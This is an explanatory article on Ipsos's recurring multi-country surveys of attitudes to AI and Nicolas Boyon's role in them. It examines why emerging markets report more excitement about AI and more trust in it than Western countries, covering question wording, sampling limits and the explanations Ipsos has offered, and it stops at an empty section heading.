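# Nicolas Boyon and Ipsos on why emerging markets are more optimistic about AI than Western countries

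## What do the Ipsos surveys ask, and what part did Nicolas Boyon play in them?

People in countries such as Indonesia, Thailand and China are more excited about artificial intelligence (AI), and trust it more, than people in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and much of Europe. The polling company Ipsos has reported similar differences since January 2022, based on a recurring survey of about 30 countries.

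The finding is associated with Nicolas Boyon, a researcher who was then Senior Vice President, Public Affairs, in Ipsos's US business. He is the contact on *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*, the press release Ipsos issued in New York on January 5, 2022, to announce the first survey. Ipsos listed a media relations specialist separately, which suggests that Boyon was included to answer questions about the research. But the release does not quote him or anyone else, and it does not show whether he wrote the questions, the text or the title.

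Boyon regularly worked on international surveys. He was the contact for a 25-country poll on trade, published as Ipsos' *Sentiment about globalization cooler than before the pandemic across the world* (2021), and for a survey on the war in Ukraine in spring 2022 (Ipsos, 2022). He was also the contact for an earlier AI poll in 27 countries, in which 41% of adults agreed that they were worried about the use of AI, 27% disagreed and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed (Ipsos, 2019). In the same poll, 48% wanted stricter regulation of companies' use of AI, and 19% wanted a ban. Its results can't be used to extend the later surveys' trends back to 2019, because it defined AI differently and had no statement about benefits, excitement or trust. Ipsos also did not compare richer with poorer countries when it announced the results.

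Boyon's name does not appear in the AI releases after January 2022. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) lists as its contact his colleague Matt Carmichael, then a senior vice president in marketing and communications. Carmichael also signed the introductions to Ipsos (2024), Ipsos (2025) and the 2026 report.

Little can be traced to Boyon by name. He was the contact for the 2019 and 2022 AI releases, but neither those nor the 2023 release quotes him on why emerging markets are more optimistic. The releases' comments about a divide between countries are unsigned company text, and being listed as the contact is not enough evidence to credit them to him.

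### The questions

Ipsos asks its AI questions on Global Advisor, its recurring online survey of adults under 75. The exact wording for the first survey is in the full report, Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Respondents were first given a definition of AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence", which is broad enough to cover a factory robot or a route planner. The interviews ended a year before ChatGPT came out, so few respondents can have had a chatbot of that kind in mind.

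Respondents then said how much they agreed or disagreed with eight statements. Two were about whether they had a good understanding of what AI is and whether they knew which products and services use it. Two were about change in their daily life, one over the past three to five years and one over the next three to five. The other four were that products and services using AI make life easier, that they have more benefits than drawbacks, that they make the respondent nervous, and that the respondent trusts companies that use AI as much as other companies.

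The trust statement compares companies that use AI with other companies, so someone who distrusts all companies equally can agree with it. Someone who thinks well of companies in general but slightly less well of those that use AI can disagree. Agreeing means that a respondent doesn't see a company's use of AI as a reason to trust it less, which is a weaker claim than saying they trust AI.

In 2023 Ipsos added two statements that deal with trust more directly: that AI will not discriminate against any group of people, and that companies using it will protect the respondent's personal data. That edition was also the first to include the statement that products and services using AI "make me excited", so Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) lists the change in excitement since December 2021 as not available. The claim that emerging markets are more *excited* about AI therefore dates from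 2023. The 2022 edition supports a related claim about benefits, trust and expected change.

Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, and a person can agree with both statements. For each statement, Ipsos adds together those who agree "very" much and those who agree "somewhat", so a country where most people agree mildly can get the same score as one where most agree strongly. The other respondents don't necessarily disagree. In the 2019 poll, which offered a middle option, about a third of respondents chose it on every statement.

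### Samples, margins and the country average

For the first survey, Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and China, and about 500 in each of 17 others. It weighted each sample to match the country's latest census, but not all the samples were representative. Ipsos says that in most emerging markets the respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

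Ipsos gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. Comparing two countries combines the uncertainty of both, so by the usual rule for independent margins, results from two samples of 500 have to differ by about 7 points, and from two samples of 1,000 by about 5, to be statistically significant. The differences between neighbouring countries in an Ipsos ranking are therefore mostly too small to be significant, while gaps of 30 or 40 points are far too large to be due to sampling error.

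In its headlines, Ipsos uses the country average, a plain mean of the country results in which Hungary counts for as much as China. This average cannot show what proportion of the world's population holds a view, and Ipsos warns in each report that it "is not intended to suggest a total result". Readers regularly take it for one. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, a widely used annual compendium, described a rise in the average from 52% to 55% as a rise in the proportion of "the global population" who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

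The average also moves when the list of countries changes. Average nervousness rose 13 points, from 39% in the first survey to 52% in the second, but it rose 12 points among the 24 countries that Ipsos compared across both. The difference is small here, but a shift of two or three points between editions may reflect the change in countries as much as a change in opinion.

### The five editions

Ipsos adopted the name AI Monitor in 2024 but counts the two earlier surveys as part of the series, since Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) introduces that year's survey as the fourth.

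| Edition | Interviews | Countries | China included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | November 19 to December 3, 2021 | 28 | Yes |
| 2023 | May 26 to June 9, 2023 | 31 | No |
| 2024 | mid-April to early May 2024 | 32 | Yes |
| 2025 | before publication in June 2025 | 30 | No |
| 2026 | before publication in 2026 | about 30 | Yes |

The dates for 2024 come from Buaya (2024), in *APAC divided on the AI revolution*, a news report on that year's results.

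Whether China is included affects the rankings because it is usually at or near the top when it takes part. It was absent in 2023, when Ipsos added Indonesia and Thailand, which went to the top of several rankings. Saudi Arabia and Russia also dropped out that year, and Ireland, New Zealand, Romania and Singapore joined. A claim such as "Indonesia is the most optimistic country" therefore applies only to the countries in one edition. Ipsos also changed its method in India, where it interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 respondents face to face in 2023 after doing the first survey entirely online.

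### What the first survey found

The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, commissioned the first survey. Ipsos had polled for the Forum before, and the contrast between emerging and rich countries was already familiar from other subjects. A study of social mobility, one of those Ipsos (2020) listed for that January's Davos meeting, had found "widespread enthusiasm about the future in emerging markets" and "rampant pessimism in mature economies". The causes of the AI results may therefore not be specific to AI.

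Ipsos and the World Economic Forum gave the 2022 results similar headlines. Ipsos's title linked opinions about AI to countries' level of economic development, and the Forum titled its release *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022). Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, is the only person quoted in the Forum's release.

Both releases give the sample as 19,504 adults in one place and, with two digits transposed, 19,054 in another. The full Ipsos report uses 19,504 throughout, which is almost certainly right because eleven samples of about 1,000 and seventeen of about 500 add up to about 19,500.

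The table gives the percentage who agreed with each of the eight statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Country average | China | United States | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of AI | 64 | 67 | 63 | South Africa 78 | Japan 41 |
| AI will profoundly change my daily life | 60 | 80 | 46 | China, Saudi Arabia 80 | Canada, Germany 44 |
| AI products make my life easier | 60 | 87 | 41 | China 87 | France 39 |
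| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 52 | 78 | 35 | China 78 | France 31 |
| I know which products use AI | 50 | 76 | 39 | China 76 | Japan 32 |
| I trust companies using AI as much as others | 50 | 76 | 35 | China 76 | Canada, France 34 |
| AI has profoundly changed my daily life | 49 | 73 | 36 | China 73 | Japan, Sweden 30 |
| AI products make me nervous | 39 | 30 | 52 | India 53 | Japan 20 |

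The statement closest to a general verdict on AI was that it has more benefits than drawbacks. In Saudi Arabia 76% agreed, as did 70% in Peru, compared with 35% in the United States, 32% in Canada and 31% in France. Trust in companies that use AI followed a similar pattern. It was 76% in China, 73% in Saudi Arabia and 68% in India, but 35% in both the United States and Britain.

These differences between countries, such as the 47-point gap between China and France, are much larger than those between demographic groups. Averaged across the 28 countries, 59% of people with higher education saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with the least education. Adults under 35 were 11 points more positive than those aged 50 to 74.

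Still, the countries divide less neatly by economic development than Ipsos's title implies. South Korea, a rich country, was at 62% on benefits, above Turkey (60%), Brazil and South Africa (both 57%) and Russia (53%). Spain, at 53%, was level with Russia. The ranking matches income more closely at its two ends than in the middle, where richer and poorer countries are mixed.

Nervousness about AI had little relation to a country's income. India (53%), South Africa (52%) and Saudi Arabia (51%) were about as nervous as the United States (52%), Australia (51%) and Britain (50%). China and France, which differed most on AI's benefits, had similar levels of nervousness, at 30% and 32%. French respondents in 2021 were mostly unconvinced of AI's benefits but not especially worried about it.

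Ipsos also named 13 areas of life, from shopping to legal rights, and asked whether AI would make each of them better or worse for the respondent and their family. The average share answering "better" was at least 70% in China, India, Saudi Arabia and all six Latin American countries, compared with 42% in Canada and 41% in Belgium. The exception is Turkey, where a clear majority had seen more benefits than drawbacks in AI, but the average across the 13 areas was 45%, lower than in the United States or France.

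Countries also differed in how much their answers varied by area. In India, the share expecting improvement stayed between 59% and 84%, while in Japan it ranged from 78% for the home to 13% for income. American answers also varied widely, with 72% expecting AI to improve their home and 16% their freedom and legal rights. Across all 28 countries, respondents were most hopeful about education and entertainment (77% each) and much less hopeful about employment (47%) and the cost of living (42%).

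## How big is the gap, and do excitement and nervousness divide countries the same way?

For the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between March 20 and April 3. On average across the countries, 51% said that products and services using AI make them excited and 50% that they make them nervous. Few countries are that evenly balanced. The table gives the percentages for twelve countries, with the change in points since 2025. It omits the change for China, which was missing from the published 2025 report, and for India, where Ipsos interviewed most respondents face to face that year.

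| Country | Excited | Change | Nervous | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | – | 40 | – |
| India | 79 | – | 63 | – |
| Thailand | 77 | −2 | 61 | +3 |
| Indonesia | 76 | −4 | 43 | 0 |
| South Korea | 74 | +5 | 40 | 0 |
| Japan | 47 | +1 | 31 | +2 |
| Germany | 37 | −8 | 41 | −5 |
| Australia | 36 | −4 | 67 | 0 |
| France | 33 | −7 | 49 | −1 |
| United States | 33 | −5 | 64 | 0 |
| Britain | 29 | −8 | 62 | +1 |
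| Canada | 26 | −5 | 67 | +3 |

Excitement is 57 points higher in China than in Canada, and 39 points higher in Indonesia than in Germany. Nervousness varies less, from 31% in Japan to 67% in Australia and Canada, and countries rank quite differently on it than on excitement.

### Two patterns

Excitement broadly separates emerging markets from high-income countries. At least 76% of respondents are excited about AI in each of the four emerging markets in the table, compared with less than 50% in every high-income country except South Korea. Nervousness divides countries differently. It is highest in the English-speaking countries, but Thailand (61%) is about as nervous as Britain (62%). Germany (41%) is about as nervous as China (40%), although Chinese respondents are more than twice as likely as Germans to be excited about AI.

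The regional averages for 2026 show the same pattern. Europe is no more nervous than Asia-Pacific (50% against 52%) but far less excited (39% against 64%). However, Asia-Pacific appears to include Australia and New Zealand, so these regions mix English-speaking countries with others. The next table puts the English-speaking countries in their own group and averages the country results from Ipsos (2025) within each group.

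| Group, 2025 | Countries | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 7 | 69 | 50 |
| Latin America | 6 | 57 | 52 |
| Continental Europe | 10 | 42 | 49 |
| English-speaking countries | 5 | 37 | 64 |

The other two countries that year were South Africa (61% excited, 47% nervous) and Turkey (67% and 58%). Excitement falls steadily from one group to the next, while nervousness is almost the same in the first three groups and at least 12 points higher in the last. Across all 30 countries, the correlation between excitement and nervousness is −0.14, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 that more excited countries are always less nervous. Without the five English-speaking countries, it is +0.19. With so few countries, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

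By July 2023, Ipsos had reported that excitement about AI was highest in emerging markets and lowest in Europe and North America, and that nervousness was highest in "all predominantly Anglophone countries". Both findings appear in the summary of its full 2023 report. The summary is unsigned, but the full report, unlike the press release for the same survey, lists Boyon as its contact.

Some later accounts have treated the two patterns as one. Ipsos' web summary of the latest edition, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), says people in Europe and North America are on average more likely to feel nervous, but the regional averages don't show this for Europe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes European and North American countries as generally less excited and more nervous, though it adds that excitement and nervousness "do not align closely" across countries.

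Excitement also varies more than nervousness between demographic groups. In the 2023 survey, 64% of the youngest generation of adults were excited, compared with 38% of baby boomers, and people with higher education were 12 percentage points more likely to be excited than those with the least education. Between 51% and 54% of people were nervous in every age, income and education group that Ipsos reported.

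Some people are both excited and nervous about AI. In Thailand the excited and nervous shares add up to 138%, so at least 38% of respondents agreed with both statements. In India the minimum is 42%. In Britain the shares add up to 91%, so the two groups need not overlap. Some of the overlap may come from a general habit of agreeing with survey statements, which differs between countries.

Other pollsters' results fit the two patterns fairly well. In a nine-country survey, YouGov found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Two other surveys, each covering 37 countries, seem at first to contradict Ipsos on nervousness. The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income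 countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries.

Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. In its survey of the previous year, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people whether they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Ipsos would count a Thai respondent who is very nervous and very excited as nervous, but Pew would not count that person as mainly concerned. Low excitement therefore raises Pew's figure for concern even where nervousness is ordinary, as in much of Europe. Wording may not explain everything, though, because Pew found about half of adults mainly concerned in Italy and Brazil, where nervousness was below average in the Ipsos survey of the same year (44% and 46%). Pew also found no country where more than three in ten adults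 were mainly excited, so Ipsos's excitement figures in the 70s and 80s are better read as widespread interest than as enthusiasm without worry.

### Countries that fit badly

South Korea is the clearest exception to a division by income. It is a high-income country, but its 2026 results are close to those of China and Indonesia, and at least 69% of its respondents have been excited in every edition since 2023. In Singapore, which is richer still, 67% were excited in 2025, the same share as in Turkey, although 58% were also nervous.

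Most of the very excited countries are in Asia, and most of the unexcited ones are in Europe or speak English, so the division between emerging and high-income countries largely overlaps with the one between Asia and the West. South Korea and Singapore make it hard to say which division matters, because they fit the one between Asia and the West better.

Japan fits neither group. In 2025 Carmichael called it "a bit of an outlier: neither excited nor nervous", and that is still true. Its excitement (47%) is well below that of the emerging markets but higher than in any of the six Western countries in the first table, and it is the least nervous of the twelve countries.

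Latin America has exceptions of a different kind. In 2025 only 43% of Argentines were excited, down from 52% a year earlier and lower than in Germany, Spain, Italy or Poland. In Chile 53% were excited and 60% were nervous, a share almost as high as Britain's. Mexico and Peru, at 65% and 66% excited, are much closer to the Asian emerging markets.

### The rise in nervousness and the later fall in excitement

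Nervousness rose by an average of 12 points between late 2021 and mid-2023 in the 24 countries surveyed both times, the biggest change in the series. The rise was 24 points in Italy, 19 in France, 18 in Australia and Chile, and 16 in Britain, Brazil and Sweden. It was 11 points in the United States, 3 in Japan and Spain, and 1 in South Africa. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022, and Ipsos has repeatedly linked the rise to it. That is plausible, but with one survey before the launch and one after, 18 months apart, the data can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events.

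The rise also made the six English-speaking countries stand out, which they had not done in the first survey. By mid-2023 they held the top six places, from Australia at 69% to Ireland at 62%, followed by India at 58%.

Over the same 18 months, the average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 3 points across the 24 countries, even as people became more nervous about it. The share rose by 8 points in Britain and 10 points in the Netherlands, although nervousness also rose sharply in both.

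Nervousness then levelled off. The country average was 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 50% in 2026, and some of that movement comes from changes in the list of countries. In his introduction to Ipsos (2024), Carmichael wrote that the first flat year could mean worry had peaked or had paused before rising again. The two editions since then look more like a plateau. Nervousness has changed more in single countries. In India it rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, which Stanford HAI highlights as the sharpest increase anywhere, but it had fallen 7 points the year before.

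Between 2025 and 2026, excitement about AI fell from 45% to 37% in Germany, from 37% to 29% in Britain, from 40% to 33% in France and from 38% to 33% in the United States. The German, British and French falls are clearly larger than sampling error, and the American one is borderline. In Britain and Canada, the latest falls continue a longer decline, from 42% in 2023 to 29% in Britain and from 37% to 26% in Canada. Excitement also fell outside the West, in Malaysia and Singapore, but rose in South Korea and South Africa.

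Nervousness did not rise as excitement fell. In the same year, nervousness fell by 5 points in Germany and did not change in the United States.

The gap in excitement has widened, but only recently. The average for the six Western countries in the first table was about 39% each year from 2023 to 2025, then fell to 32% in 2026. The average for Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea stayed between 75% and 77% throughout, so the gap grew from 36 to 38 points in the first three years to 43 in 2026. All of the widening comes from the drop in the Western countries. It would be smaller if the Asian group included Malaysia and Singapore, where excitement also fell, and a single year's change may reverse.

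The 47-point gap between China and France in agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks had hardly changed by 2025. Agreement had risen by 9 points in China and 10 in France since the first survey, according to Stanford HAI, which obtained unpublished Chinese results for 2025 from Ipsos. Stanford HAI also describes a clear rise in optimism, from an average of 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. However, the Ipsos report gives a 2025 average of 56% across 30 countries, and adding China could raise it by only about a point.

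### Trust

On average across the 32 countries in 2026, 55% of people trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, and 47% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Both figures are within a percentage point of those for 2025. In Britain, 38% trusted AI not to discriminate and 37% trusted companies using AI to protect their data, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

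The table gives the 2025 results for the same countries as before, apart from China. It includes a third statement, that *people* can be trusted not to discriminate.

| Country, 2025 | AI will not discriminate | People will not discriminate | Companies using AI will protect my data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 78 | 67 | 72 |
| Thailand | 78 | 68 | 70 |
| India | 67 | 66 | 66 |
| South Korea | 52 | 33 | 39 |
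| Germany | 47 | 44 | 41 |
| Australia | 40 | 39 | 33 |
| Japan | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| Britain | 38 | 37 | 33 |
| France | 38 | 34 | 31 |
| United States | 37 | 33 | 33 |
| Canada | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| Country average | 54 | 45 | 48 |

The gap in trust is about as large as the gap in excitement, and it has been fairly stable. The share of people who trust companies to protect their data was 40 points higher in Thailand than in the United States in 2023 and 37 points higher in 2025. In China, 66% trusted companies with their data in 2024, and 76% trusted AI not to discriminate.

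Trust in AI follows excitement more closely than it follows nervousness. People in France and Japan are less nervous than Americans but trust AI no more. The main exception is again South Korea, where people are about as excited as elsewhere in Asia but trust companies with their data only about as much as Europeans do. Hungary and Italy are exceptions in the other direction. Fewer than half of respondents in each country were excited about AI, but more than half trusted companies that use AI with their data, and 60% in Hungary and 57% in Italy trusted AI not to discriminate.

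The figures in the column on trust in people suggest that much of the trust gap is not specific to AI. Indonesians and Thais were about twice as likely as Americans to trust AI not to discriminate, and also about twice as likely to trust other people not to. Sweden had the lowest trust in both, at 28% for AI and 22% for people. In nearly every country, including the most sceptical ones, respondents trusted AI not to discriminate at least slightly more than they trusted other people.

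## How have Boyon and Ipsos explained the gap?

Ipsos has offered five explanations of the gap since 2022, none of them under Boyon's name. The first appeared in unsigned company text, Matt Carmichael gave the next three, and Ben Page gave the fifth as the company's chief executive.

Three of the five explanations use things the AI Monitor measures: how well people think they understand AI, whether they trust their government to regulate it, and whether they expect it to help their country's economy. The table gives the percentages for 14 of the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in 2025. The last two rows show how closely each measure correlates with excitement and nervousness across all 30.

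| Country, 2025 | Good understanding of AI | Trust government to regulate AI | AI will improve the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 74 | 81 | 57 |
| Indonesia | 91 | 76 | 49 |
| Malaysia | 70 | 73 | 54 |
| Thailand | 79 | 70 | 54 |
| India | 67 | 65 | 49 |
| Germany | 59 | 49 | 28 |
| Turkey | 73 | 48 | 31 |
| South Korea | 70 | 46 | 29 |
| Australia | 67 | 46 | 26 |
| France | 59 | 42 | 28 |
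| Canada | 59 | 40 | 20 |
| Britain | 64 | 39 | 24 |
| Japan | 41 | 32 | 21 |
| United States | 66 | 31 | 28 |
| Country average | 67 | 54 | 34 |
| *Correlation with excitement* | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| *Correlation with nervousness* | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

All three measures tend to be higher where people are more excited, but none correlates much with nervousness. Even the 0.25 correlation between understanding and nervousness is due to Japan, which is lowest on both. So none of the three can explain why English-speaking countries are more nervous than others.

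The correlations with excitement are also weak evidence about causes. Asian and Western countries differ in many ways, and almost anything more common in Asia will correlate with excitement about AI.

### Understanding of AI

In the January 2022 press release that listed Boyon as its contact, Ipsos wrote that trust in companies that use AI "is highly correlated with familiarity". Trust and familiarity were both higher in emerging markets. A chart in the full report plots this trust against the share of people in each country who say they have a good understanding of AI. The relationship is real but loose, as claimed understanding accounts for about a third of the variation in trust between the 28 countries (Ipsos gives an R² of 0.343, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.59).

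Others have concluded that understanding causes trust, though neither document claims this. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022), a Canadian report on the same survey, warned that receptivity to AI would be "seriously hampered unless [citizens and consumers] become more knowledgeable about AI overall". Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum went further, saying that to trust AI, "people must know and understand exactly what AI is", according to Namibia Economist's *Potential uptake of artificial intelligence tested in World Economic Forum opinion survey*.

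The first survey already contained strong counterexamples. Chinese respondents were only 4 percentage points more likely than Americans to claim a good understanding of AI, but more than twice as likely to trust companies that use it. South Koreans were much more likely than Italians to say they understood AI (72% against 42%), but about equally likely to trust the companies (46% against 48%). In the 2026 results, Malaysians and Americans claim almost the same understanding (70% and 69%), but 71% of Malaysians are excited about AI, compared with 33% of Americans.

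Understanding AI does not seem to make people less nervous about it either. In the first survey, 73% of business owners said they understood AI, above the average of 64%, and 61% trusted companies that use it. But 48% of business owners were nervous about AI products, compared with 39% of all respondents.

Ipsos's second measure of familiarity, whether people say they know which types of products and services use AI, correlates much more closely with trust than the first. Its correlation with trust was 0.92 in 2022, and its correlation with excitement was 0.95 in 2025, higher than for any measure in the table. This may not explain the gap, because correlations this high suggest that the two statements partly capture the same thing, which could be daily contact with AI products or a habit of agreeing with survey statements.

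People can also say they understand AI without understanding it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes a separate international survey in which people in emerging economies again reported more AI training and literacy than those in advanced ones. Overall, two in five respondents had any AI-related training or education, yet three in five said they could use AI effectively.

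In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tried to measure AI knowledge externally and found the opposite pattern. They combined Ipsos data for 27 countries with an index from Tortoise Media, and found that people were more receptive to AI in countries with lower AI literacy. From their studies of individuals, they argue that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and feel awe at it.

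The country result may reflect the gap between richer and poorer countries, and I would not read it as showing that Indonesians know less about AI than Americans do. The index covers AI education, skills and jobs, so it measures a country's specialists more than its general public, and rich countries have obvious advantages on it. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) argues that one of the studies of individuals shows people with lower literacy trying a wider range of AI-labelled products, rather than being more receptive to AI in general.

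### Trust in government to regulate AI

In 2025 Ipsos added the statement "I trust the government of [market] to regulate AI responsibly" to test another theory. On average 54% agreed. Singapore had the highest share, at 81%, and the United States the lowest, at 31%. In his introduction to that year's report, Carmichael wrote that the American figure "could certainly account for some of the high levels of nervousness" there.

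The United States fits this theory well, since Americans were among the most nervous, but most other countries do not. In Japan, only 32% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI, almost the same as in the United States, but 29% were nervous, the lowest share in the survey. Singapore had the highest trust but above-average nervousness (58%), and in India trust and nervousness were both 65%. Without Japan, the correlation between trust and nervousness is only slightly negative, at about −0.1.

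Carmichael also noted that many of the most excited countries have high trust in government regulation, and the correlation of 0.71 supports this. But South Koreans and Turks were very excited despite below-average trust, and relatively few Argentines were excited even though 61% trusted their government on AI.

It is less clear that trust in regulation causes the excitement. People who already like AI may see less need to regulate it, and so find it easier to trust their government to do so. As with the other trust questions, the answers may also partly reflect general trust, since countries that trusted their government to regulate AI also tended to trust other people not to discriminate (a correlation of 0.68).

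Distrust could even make AI more attractive. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) suggest that people may welcome AI either because they trust their institutions to manage it or because they distrust those institutions and hope a machine will be fairer. Their World Values Survey data cannot show whether either explanation is right. But if both are, a single correlation between trust and excitement would not reveal them.

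### Hopes for the economy

In 2025, Carmichael wrote that "perhaps the most compelling reason" for the differences in enthusiasm was that people in many of the most positive countries were much more likely to think AI would improve their economies. Ipsos wrote more cautiously in its press release that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks", and named Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia as examples.

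This is the strongest of the three correlations in the table, at 0.84. South Korea and Turkey are again the main exceptions. Only 29% of South Koreans expected AI to improve their economy, about the same share as in the United States, France and Germany (28% each), but South Koreans were far more excited about AI.

A harder test is whether excitement changes when economic hopes do. In Indonesia and Thailand, those hopes have fallen sharply since 2023.

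| Year | Indonesia: AI will improve the economy | Indonesia: excited | Thailand: AI will improve the economy | Thailand: excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 58 | 75 | 62 | 80 |
| 2024 | 54 | 76 | 53 | 76 |
| 2025 | 49 | 80 | 54 | 79 |
| 2026 | 38 | 76 | 41 | 77 |

The share expecting economic improvement fell by about 20 points in each country, far more than sampling error could produce, while excitement barely changed. By 2026, more than a third of people in each country must have been excited about AI without expecting it to improve the economy. Hope for the national economy does not seem to be keeping excitement high there.

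The theory has more support in other countries. In Brazil, the share expecting AI to help the economy fell from 51% in 2023 to 37% in 2025, and excitement fell from 66% to 57%. Across the 29 countries surveyed in both years, changes in the two measures had a correlation of 0.51. Some of this correlation may come from the samples, because Ipsos interviews new people each year and a more cheerful group will give more positive answers to both questions. Still, the claim that economic hopes and excitement move independently would be too strong.

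The larger problem is that expecting AI to help the economy is itself an optimistic opinion about AI. Someone who thinks well of AI will probably say both that it is exciting and that it will help the economy, without either belief causing the other. A fuller explanation would have to account for why people in some countries are more optimistic about AI than people in others.

### Protecting or changing the status quo

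In his introduction to the 2026 report, Carmichael wrote that dividing countries into emerging and established markets was too easy. He instead proposed a division between wanting to protect the status quo and wanting to change it. His reasoning seems to be that AI is likely to bring disruption, which threatens people who want to keep what they have and offers an opportunity to people who hope for something better.

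Unlike a division by income, this one does not automatically make South Korea's excitement an exception, because a rich country can still contain many people who want change. But that flexibility makes the idea hard to test. None of the AI questions in the 2022 or 2025 editions measures whether people want to protect or change the status quo, so it is easy to place each country on whichever side fits its attitude to AI.

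Carmichael also writes in the introduction that two in three people in every market think AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental costs, but the survey's charts show an average of 49%, with 39% disagreeing. Ipsos reports in its web summary that disagreement is more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

In 2025 Carmichael cited Ipsos Global Trends, the company's broader study of public attitudes, which found that most people believe technology is needed to solve the world's problems, and that most of those people also feel technological progress is "destroying our lives". This shows that mixed feelings about AI fit a wider unease about technology, but not that people in emerging markets want change more than people in the West do.

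There is better evidence for the general idea that attitudes people already hold shape their views of AI. Flanders and Nungsari analysed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity, and among the leading predictors in every country. However, the countries they group as religious-traditional had the most favourable average view of AI without being especially optimistic about science. That doesn't fit well with a simple contrast between people who want change and people who resist it, although someone can be religiously traditional and still want a very different economy.

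### Youth, growth and nostalgia

Page was explaining Asia's optimism in general, not its optimism about AI. In an interview, IN Diplomacy asked him why people in countries such as Indonesia and China were so confident about the future. He gave three reasons. Many Asian countries have younger populations than the West, and young people tend to be more optimistic. Decades of exceptional growth have made the present look much better than the past. And most people in Europe and the United States say they would like their country to be "the way it used to be".

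Page himself noted that not all Asian countries are young. South Korea and China are ageing quickly, yet both are among the countries most excited about AI. Carmichael wrote in 2025 that Ipsos had considered whether countries' median age was the main reason for the differences in attitudes to AI "and found that it was not", though the report gives no figures for this.

Growth is a more promising explanation than income because it fits some countries that income does not. South Korea and Singapore are rich now, but many of their older residents remember being much poorer. Japan's long boom ended around 1990, and its respondents are less excited about AI. Growth fits some other countries less well. Ireland and Poland have also grown quickly over recent decades, but only 41% and 49% of their respondents were excited in 2025, compared with 61% in South Africa, where growth has been slow for years.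 Ipsos has not published an analysis testing whether growth explains its AI results.

Western nostalgia is the closest thing here to evidence for Carmichael's argument about the status quo, but it is ambiguous. People who want their country to be as it used to be are unhappy with how it is now, so in one sense they want change too. Page also said that a large share of people in Europe and the United States expect their children to be poorer than themselves, which could make them wary of any new disruption, including AI. But he gave no comparable figures for Asia, and did not say whether the more nostalgic people within a country are also less excited about AI.

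## Could the samples, answering habits or experience of AI account for the gap?

In its explanations, Ipsos treats the gap as a difference of opinion between whole populations. Some of the gap could instead come from whom Ipsos interviews and how they tend to answer survey questions.

### Who was interviewed

In 2023 Ipsos warned that 14 of its 31 samples were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, and said they reflected its more "connected" part. These include the samples from Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia, India, Turkey and most of Latin America, but also from two rich countries, Ireland and Singapore. The other 17, including those from the United States, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, broadly represent adults under 75.

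The split between these two groups of samples closely matches the gap in excitement. Excitement averaged 66% in the 14 connected samples and 44% in the 17 representative ones. Among the countries with representative samples, only South Korea (76%) had more than 51% of respondents excited. Argentina, the only Latin American country with a representative sample, was the least excited in its region, at 46%.

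In 2023, excitement was 12 points higher among the most educated respondents than among the least educated, while the gap between Indonesia and the United States was 39 points. Even if every Indonesian respondent had higher education and almost no one else in Indonesia did, that difference between the sample and the population would account for roughly 12 of the 39 points.

A realistic figure is lower. Suppose that 60% of a sample had higher education and 10% had the least education, in a country where the true shares were 20% and 50%. The sample would overstate excitement by about 5 points. Excitement varies by a similar amount with income, from 50% in the bottom group to 61% in the top one. The two effects can't simply be added, because educated people tend to earn more.

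Age makes a bigger difference. In 2023, 64% of Gen Z were excited, compared with 60% of Millennials, 51% of Gen X and 38% of baby boomers. But countries differ much less in age than these generations do. If Gen Z and Millennials made up 70% of adults in one country and boomers 10%, while in another the shares were 45% and 30%, the share of people excited would be only about 5 points higher in the younger country. That would also be a real difference between the populations rather than a fault in the samples.

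These estimates have two weaknesses. They use averages across 31 countries, and education may matter more in Indonesia than in Sweden. Also, outside India, everyone they compare, whether more or less educated, took the survey online. People who are offline may think quite differently about AI, or not think about it at all, and Ipsos's figures contain almost no information about them.

South Korea's sample is representative, and its respondents are as excited about AI as those in some connected samples. But this is only one country, and other surveys provide a better test.

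### Two surveys with other designs

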